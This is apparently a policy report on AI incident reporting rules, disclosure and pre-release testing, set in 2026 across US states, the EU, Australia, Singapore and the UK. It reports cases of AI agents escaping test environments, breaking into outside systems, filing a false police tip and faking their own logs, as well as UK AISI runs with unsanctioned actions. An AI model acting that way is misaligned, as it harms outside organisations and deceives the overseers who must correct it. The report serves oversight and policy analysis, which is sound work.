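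California's 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although Fischer and Presta describe it as covering any accident that poses such a risk. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. Suppose an agent has escaped its developer's control and is about to switch off a hospital's ventilators. A warning would be most useful then, but the loss of control is not a critical safety incident until it injures someone, so the 24-hour rule doesn't clearly apply unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. New York and Illinois copied both the rule and the definition of a critical safety incident.

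### Six dates in every incident

Up to six dates matter in reporting an incident: when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer judged it reportable, and when an authority, the victim and the public each learned of it. The laws in the table mainly govern the time between detection and notice to an authority. None of them requires the developer to tell the victim, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

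In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent got into the Australian statistics portal on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI identified the intrusion in August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted a review of its agents' past activity. The review involved 50 petabytes of data, in which AI systems flagged suspicious material that people then examined.

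According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government. If that is right, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for about 53 of the 84 days, and for the other 31 or so it knew but had not told Australia. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September. The formal notice arrived a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

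The false tip to Philadelphia police followed a similar course. Anthropic's model submitted it on 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of the delay came before detection. Once Anthropic knew, it took one to two and a half weeks to notify the department, and it published its account two days later.

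In the third case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta say the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. May to September is longer than that, so they are presumably counting from when Google learned of the intrusions, which would have been in July or early August.

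An outside testing laboratory can add another delay, because it has to notice an incident and tell the developer. If the laboratory knew of an incident for three weeks before telling the developer, the developer's reporting deadline would normally start only after those three weeks. The state laws require only the developer to report, but the laboratory could also do so, because all three states must accept reports from members of the public.

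### Deadlines and slow discovery

None of the three events clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident, so no state deadline would have applied. If the definition had covered them, and if OpenAI identified the Medicare intrusion on 10 August, a month before its email, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the notice forward to 25 August, and a 72-hour deadline to 13 August. Even with the 72-hour deadline, Australia would have learned of the intrusion 56 days after it happened.

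A deadline would have done even less in Philadelphia. A 72-hour rule would have saved between 4 and 13 days out of 81. Under California's rule, Anthropic could have complied fully by sending its notice on the day it did, or at most a day or so earlier.

These deadlines could not have made either company find its incident sooner. They may discourage careful searching, because the 15-day and 72-hour periods never start for a developer that doesn't review its old logs. Counting from the event would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise a company for failing to report something it could not reasonably have known about.

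A better remedy is to require monitoring, and the EU has gone furthest in doing so. Article 55 requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. Companies that have signed the Code must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. According to act legal, the Commission's reason is that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten before a provider learns of an incident. It therefore wants companies to continuously document what their systems do, before anything goes wrong.

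The state laws contain a weaker duty of this kind. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A company that promised weekly log reviews and never carried them out would be in breach even if it had no incident to report. But a company can promise very little, and the duty covers only critical safety incidents. Illinois will not require the framework until 2028, a year after its reporting rule takes effect.

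Regulators may also find it hard to tell how long a developer took to discover an incident. Under the state laws, the reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the date the developer discovered it. Without that date, an official cannot tell from the form how quickly the company noticed the incident or whether it met its reporting deadline. The state offices could add the question themselves. The EU Code already requires a timeline of the incident, along with the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

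### The US federal position

No federal statute clearly requires AI companies to report that a model has broken out of its test environment. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor substitute. Fischer and Presta point out that it requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who intended it.

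The White House has tried to fill the gap by demanding disclosure. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately.

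The demand leaves most of the table's columns blank, although "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours. A developer would need to know whether the time runs from its first suspicion or from a confirmed finding, which office to contact, and what happens if it reports late. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The following day, NIST and the two security agencies published voluntary guidance that creates channels for sharing information, so a company that wants to report an incident has somewhere to send its report.

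State law could make a future federal reporting process binding, even if the federal government makes it voluntary. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law.

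The other two states attach further conditions. New York requires developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois will accept a federal alternative only if that alternative also requires independent audits. Unless Michael's process includes audits, developers will have to keep reporting separately to Illinois.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia has responded to the Medicare breach with plans for a new law. Its government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. Some accounts make the result sound more settled than it is. Head Topics reports that Australia "will introduce" mandatory standards, whereas UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a story in *The Guardian*, says that the government will consider six obligations for AI companies:

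- maintaining safety controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
- identifying and managing serious risks;
- promptly notifying the government of incidents;
- allowing independent assessments of models;
- publishing safety frameworks;
- responding to changes in standards and rules.

According to both accounts, there will be a new AI safety regulator, and the review favoured reporting within a fixed time. Nobody has yet announced the time limit. Prime Minister Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would mandate "a proper mode of notification". This addresses a problem a deadline alone would not, because OpenAI could have met a 72-hour limit by emailing the same public inbox. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

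The review also proposed that officials consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Under current law, OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI had told another government agency about the intrusion, but the police still had no report to act on, so the form of the notice mattered as well as its date.

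Singapore has asked AI firms to report incidents quickly but has not written a rule requiring it. On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so governments could understand events in real time. Two days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert the affected Singaporean agencies and organisations immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

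Lehane's promise lets OpenAI decide when it is confident, and in the Medicare case the company lost about a month at that stage. A promise to report "immediately" adds little if it applies only after a long internal investigation. New York's reasonable-belief standard would put more pressure on the company to speak early. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster" with Australia. He also said the company supports reporting rules in legislation or regulation, with each government choosing its own deadline within common standards.

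Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response, model evaluation and testing standards. These exchanges could help officials understand an incident report, but they do not commit Anthropic to sending one by any particular time.

### The EU's information requests

The AI Office is the only one of these authorities known to have formally questioned developers under a binding AI law. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright.

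A request for information is binding, and a company can be fined for ignoring it or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can go on to evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had reached the internet and broken into other organisations. Some reports went further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and "opened an investigation". The word "investigation" is fair if it includes sending questions, but it doesn't mean that formal proceedings had begun.

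Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The proceedings might not test the reporting deadline. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and assessing risk is a separate duty from reporting. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. If it pursues only the risk assessments, companies will still not know how many days "without undue delay" allows.

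### Early notice and verified notice

With early notice, the victim of an intrusion can fix the vulnerability, save its logs and check what else the agent touched. After 84 days, some of those logs may no longer exist. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is roughly right, 72 hours is a long time to leave a victim uninformed. His figure is for vulnerabilities in general, and a test agent's intrusion does not necessarily reveal the flaw to anyone else, but if one agent found it without help, another probably could too.

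Early notice also helps authorities connect events. An official might learn from even two short, incomplete notices that agents from different companies had exploited the same weakness.

The argument for waiting is that first impressions are often wrong. OpenAI used AI to flag suspicious material in its 50 petabytes of data, and such a search could easily produce false alarms. In the Hugging Face breach, agents had faked parts of their own logs, so a quick reading could have misled investigators. Premature warnings also burden the recipients. A police department that received ten mistaken alerts about invented tips would waste detectives' time on each and might pay less attention to later ones.

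Governments also differ in how soon they want to be told. Lehane said that some ask for "a really deep analysis" before OpenAI approaches them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, since it had just waited too long, but the difference is real. A small agency with no AI specialists may be unable to do much with a raw log file.

Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before the systems resume operation. Nobody could do all this well in three days, but only preserving the evidence has to begin at once, and sending the victim a short notice would not prevent any of the other tasks.

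The state laws require very little in the first report, and a developer can amend it later. They also prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reports an incident on reasonable grounds and turns out to be wrong therefore faces little risk under these laws, though its lawyers may still worry about other lawsuits.

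The case for early notice is stronger when an agent has entered an outside organisation's systems. The developer only needs to establish that the agent was there, and the victim can help investigate the rest. More time is reasonable when an incident happened entirely inside the developer's own systems and assessing it requires a difficult judgement, such as whether a model's deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In that case, no outsider is waiting to repair anything, and a hasty assessment may be worthless.

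The EU Code comes closest to combining speed with accuracy, because it requires a first report within days, regular updates and a final report after the incident is over. But the first report can take as long as 15 days under both the Code and California's law. New York and Illinois will receive an early notice, but under their laws a developer "may" amend it but doesn't have to, so they could receive nothing beyond that first short statement. New York's office could demand a final report, because it has the power to require more information after an incident.

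## What governments publish about AI incidents

Under most AI reporting laws, companies file reports with the government, and the reports are not published. California will have to write an annual summary of the reports it receives, without naming companies. The clearest account of an AI incident that a government body has published so far comes from a British institute with no regulatory powers, and it describes the institute's own test.

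### Confidential reports in California and the EU

SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. It also exempts whistleblowers' reports and developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Under the text that AGORA archives, state officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

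From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise those same interests. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish the report, although documents sent to a legislature usually become public. The Attorney General must write a similar report about whistleblowers.

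The first summary may contain very little. It will cover only critical safety incidents, and Mission Local reported that state officials decided the Hugging Face breach was not one. If the office reports no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened or the definition excluded everything that did. Keeping companies anonymous is also difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed one incident and newspapers had covered only one, readers could identify the company without being given its name. If the office blurred the details enough to protect the company, engineers elsewhere would learn little from them.

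In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information the AI Office obtains from frontier developers. Officials must protect trade secrets, national security and the conduct of investigations, among other things. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings, so the Act permits some publicity, but Article 55 does not require any. The EU also does not require developers to share lessons with each other routinely, as GovAI points out, so a detailed report may help only the officials who read it.

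### The UK institute's report on its own test

UK AISI published its account on 4 August 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute's security team had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems a week earlier. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs on seven models, and took 19 unsanctioned actions in those 10 runs.

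Staff ended the runs within about an hour of the alert. Their investigation found that some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test, but it found no real-world harm from the runs. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, qualifies the finding of no harm with "to the best of our knowledge".

The agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate does not apply to AI products. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in commercial versions. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task.

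The 8% figure also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. This means agents overstepped in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs on the other five models. If the institute had run those five models more often, the overall figure would have been lower even though no model was safer. The percentages for each model are also rough, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and some agents built on what earlier ones had done.

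The incident is still worrying. The faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

UK AISI was reporting on its own test, so it had the logs and did not have to ask a company for access. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved, and that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. A government institute that published a 35-page technical report on a failure of its own procedures is unlikely to have been staging a publicity stunt for the developers' tools, though some commentators suspected this of incidents of this kind, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

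But the institute also decided which actions counted as unsanctioned and whether they had harmed anyone. GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, supported part of the account by confirming that the activity there broke its terms of service. Outsiders have to trust the institute on the rest until someone else examines the evidence. The institute said it intended to have the research nonprofit METR do this, although the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

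The report is weak evidence that governments will publish what companies tell them, because UK AISI was describing something it had done itself, not a confidential filing from a developer. A regulator would have to consider the developer's trade secrets and any enforcement action before publishing such a filing.

### The halt at CAISSI

The American counterpart, CAISI, used to publish assessments of AI models. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article relies on unnamed sources, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also dates the halt to June. The centre continued to test models internally.

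The centre still lacked a permanent leader in November. The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the centre's $10 million a year. Transformer puts it at almost six times and says the institute has more than three times the staff. A small budget limits how much the centre can test, but publication stopped because of an order from officials.

The comparison with UK AISI is imperfect because the American centre had been publishing assessments of models, not accounts of incidents. The halt still makes incidents harder to understand. After a model breaks out of a test, its developer may blame an unusual configuration or say that new safeguards have solved the problem. A public assessment by government scientists would give outsiders some way to check these claims.

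Governments can have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a model's hacking ability might help an attacker choose a tool, and Cairncross and his allies wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. These are reasons to remove dangerous details or delay a report, but much weaker reasons to withhold every assessment. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

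### Company accounts and METR's inquiry

The public therefore learns about most incidents from the companies themselves, as with the roughly 30 accounts TechRadar counted. A developer can publish only the incidents it has noticed, and may choose not to publish all of them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asks how often such events happen elsewhere, but company accounts can't show that or which company is safest. A company with ten published incidents may have worse safeguards than one with two, or it may have searched its logs more carefully.

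OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face breach by letting outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models.

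OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine related incidents before or after the attack, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had over 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

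METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. This is more troubling, because even honest investigators have a reason to soften their criticism if they depend on developers to invite them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American transport accidents, and wanted legislators to compel them if they didn't.

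Despite these limits, the inquiry was worth having. It produced the evidence about faked logs that bears on California's deception provision, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they raised questions about gaps in their data. METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents, but its count includes some in which agents faked results, so it is not directly comparable with TechRadar's.

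### Databases built from news reports

Three public databases cover a much wider range of AI harms, such as fraud with faked videos and chatbots that may have encouraged suicide. Sean McGregor, a researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because he saw companies repeating each other's mistakes. He hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but he concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this hasn't happened the way he wanted.

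The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from international news. According to Eurasia Review, the OECD acknowledges that public reporting captures only part of what occurs. A failure inside a company's test environment will normally not appear in the monitor unless someone discloses it. An increase in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would also need to know how often people used the systems without trouble.

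The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by type, cause and severity. It doesn't collect incidents of its own, so anything missing from the database is missing from the tracker too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method on ten incidents, which two human experts also classified.

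The experts agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Several models agreed at least that closely with the answers the experts settled on after discussion. But because that level is low, a model can match it and still rate severity poorly.

The models did worse at assigning the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on every measure after the researchers improved its instructions, but they developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. The researchers plan a larger study. Until then, the tracker's severity ratings are better suited to finding cases worth reading than to measuring whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

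### Does publication discourage candour?

McGregor blames liability for companies' reluctance to share. Someone suing for damages must prove harm, and an incident record is a written account of it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case whose outcome could affect roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits. Lawyers at AI companies could reasonably conclude that courts will treat defective software like other defective products, which strengthens Hoefer's concern about candid reports.

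The fear of lawsuits is a better argument against writing incident reports than against publishing them. Plaintiffs can often obtain a company's internal documents through legal discovery, even if those documents were never public. California's exemption stops people from requesting a report from the state, but it does not protect the developer's own copy from a court order. Confidential filing therefore gives a company less protection than it may appear to. Publication does add a risk, because it may alert people to claims they would otherwise never have known they had, but it is hard to sympathise with a company that wants to avoid liability by keeping those people uninformed.

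The disclosures of 2026 are some evidence against the argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts without special legal protection. But most of those incidents did little damage, so the companies had little to fear from lawsuits. Nobody yet knows how frank a developer would be after one of its agents killed someone. Google confirmed its model's intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them, which suggests that developers don't always volunteer such information even when the damage is small.

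### Safe harbours and other remedies

In September 2026, GovAI published seven recommendations for reporting laws:

1. Include near misses in compulsory reporting.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
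6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

Independent investigation would do the most to remedy the weaknesses of METR's inquiry, especially if investigators could choose their own scope and publish without the company's permission. It depends on the rule about preserving data, because no investigator can read a deleted log. Sharing lessons across the industry is a more modest goal than publication, and a channel open only to developers would not inform outsiders such as the police in Philadelphia. Frontier Model Forum members have already agreed to share safety information, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used.

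*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a safe harbour from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. McGregor wants AI companies to adopt aviation's blameless culture, where people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a recurrence rather than punish them.

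One objection to an AI safe harbour is that it would protect the company that built the product and profits from it, whereas aviation's confidential reporting mainly protects individuals, such as pilots. A broad safe harbour could also leave a victim without compensation because the company had filed its report on time. Liability also gives developers a reason to build better safeguards if they expect to pay for the damage their agents do.

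A narrower safe harbour would answer much of this criticism. The law could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could deny protection to companies that hide information or ignore a failure they have already reported. Some companies would still find this protection too weak, since a report can show a plaintiff's lawyer where to look for evidence.

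A company may report incidents more candidly to an agency that cannot fine it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes schemes run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. An agency without such powers usually cannot compel a reluctant company to report, so it would need to work alongside a compulsory scheme.

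McGregor offers two more cautious proposals. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. This might make products safer, but people outside the company would learn nothing new. He advises governments to begin by collecting AI security incidents, because they have long published software flaws and companies object less to it. A scheme limited to security would probably miss the invented murder tip and the visa applications, since neither involved a break-in. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal incident reporting, with voluntary elements at first.

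An article in Eurasia Review suggests pairing confidential technical reports with public summaries. Each summary would describe an incident's scope and consequences, the limits of the investigation and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence, but omit details that would help an attacker. The article acknowledges that careful reporting is expensive and that smaller developers might need shared templates and facilities.

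The case for naming the company in such a summary is strongest when an AI agent has affected outsiders. The victims may need to look for other damage, and they can often disclose the incident themselves, as Hugging Face did. Anonymity makes more sense for a near miss inside a developer's own systems, because the company could easily have said nothing.

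## What developers disclose before release

Pre-release disclosure has four steps, in rising order of strength:

1. **Publishing documents.** The developer describes the model to the public.
2. **Notifying an authority.** The developer tells a government body that the model exists, or sends it information about the risks.
3. **Giving test access.** The developer lets a government or another outside body examine the model itself.
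4. **Needing approval.** The developer may not release the model until an authority permits it, as with new medicines.

The scale ranks disclosures by how much outsiders can influence a release, not by how much they learn. A frank system card may contain more information than a short notice to a regulator.

| Scheme | Step | Compulsory? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Publishing documents | No | Common practice among large developers |
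| California's SB 53: transparency reports | Publishing documents | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act: transparency reports | Publishing documents | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53: summaries of risks from internal use | Notifying an authority | Yes, for large developers | In force |
| EU AI Act: notice of a powerful model | Notifying an authority | Yes | In force |
| EU Code of Practice: safety framework and Model Report | Notifying an authority | Only for companies that sign | In force |
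| US executive order of October 2023 | Notifying an authority | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Agreements with CAISI (now CAISSI) | Test access | No | Active |
| Testing by UK AISI | Test access | No | Active |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Test access | No | Framework finished but unpublished |
| American AI Security Act | Approval, with a time limit | Yes | Bill in Congress |

No scheme in force reaches the fourth step. Governments require developers to publish documents and send notices, but rely on the developers' consent to test a model.

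### System cards and California's transparency reports

Much of the evidence in a system card comes from the developer's own tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains how developers run these tests. Evaluators send the model harmful requests and record whether it refuses, suggests a safe alternative or helps. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions.

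The test results that developers disclose depend heavily on how they test the model. In November 2026, Anthropic published a research paper arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A developer could truthfully report in a system card that a model refused almost every harmful request, even if the model would comply after a user rephrased the request ten times.

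California's legislature passed SB 53 partly because developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent. According to the text that AGORA archives, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report lists the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer can meet these requirements without reporting any safety tests.

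Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A system card that contains this information counts as the transparency report, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run. The summaries cover assessments that the company made under its own framework, so a company that commits to little testing in its framework will have little to summarise. The company may also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

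A company can publish the report at the same moment it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. The duty applies only when the company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outside evaluator or using it inside the company doesn't count.

### Notices and reports to the EU

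Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model long before its release. According to The Decoder, an early draft of the Code of Practice would have set a fixed deadline for notice, two weeks before training began.

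The AI Office learns from this notice that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not much about whether it is dangerous. Companies that sign the Code must supply more. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), requires a written framework for managing risk. A company must finalize the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the office should normally have one no later than about a week before release.

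The framework must contain some things that a system card may leave out. If the company divides a risk into tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must also describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects its decisions to develop, sell or use a model.

The framework applies to the company's models generally. A second document, the Model Report, covers a particular model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must submit it to the AI Office before they put the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must also go through the Code's risk-management process before major decisions, including significant updates to existing models.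 CSET considers this process far more demanding than what the industry was doing.

Under the Code, a developer can still lawfully release a model before the AI Office has evaluated or approved it. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. The AI Office can evaluate a model and, in serious cases, restrict it.

### Test access since 2023

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, in part through independent experts. The promise was not legally binding, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. The order did not let the government demand the models themselves.

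President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He could end the duty without a vote in Congress because it came from an executive order, not a statute.

Government testing developed separately, through agreements with companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that governments accepted a role in testing new models at the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026, access to major new models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, but they survived the change of president, while the compulsory duty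 lasted less than 15 months.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements to let the US government test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then, the US centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although Meta was not among them.

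The agreements let government scientists examine the models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the original two did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Developers could also release a model regardless of what the scientists found.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a more formal process for models with advanced hacking abilities. He had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That version reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, while the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30.

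The process has four parts:

1. **A classified benchmark.** Federal agencies develop secret tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. **A designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** A participating developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
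4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, although CBS News and others describe the period simply as days before release. If the partners then have the model for a month before the public does, the government could have it for two months before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order also allows a developer to offer only a week.

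Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may be unable to tell whether its model is covered. The order lets developers ask the government while a model is still in development, but a company that would prefer not to know can choose not to ask.

The order also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone design a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI can examine such risks under its own agreements, but the 30-day process would not apply. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which cites reporting by Politico, the government planned to vet only the most advanced products of American developers.

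The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore belongs on the third step. Developers can decline to take part, and those that take part can release their models even if the NSA's findings are alarming.

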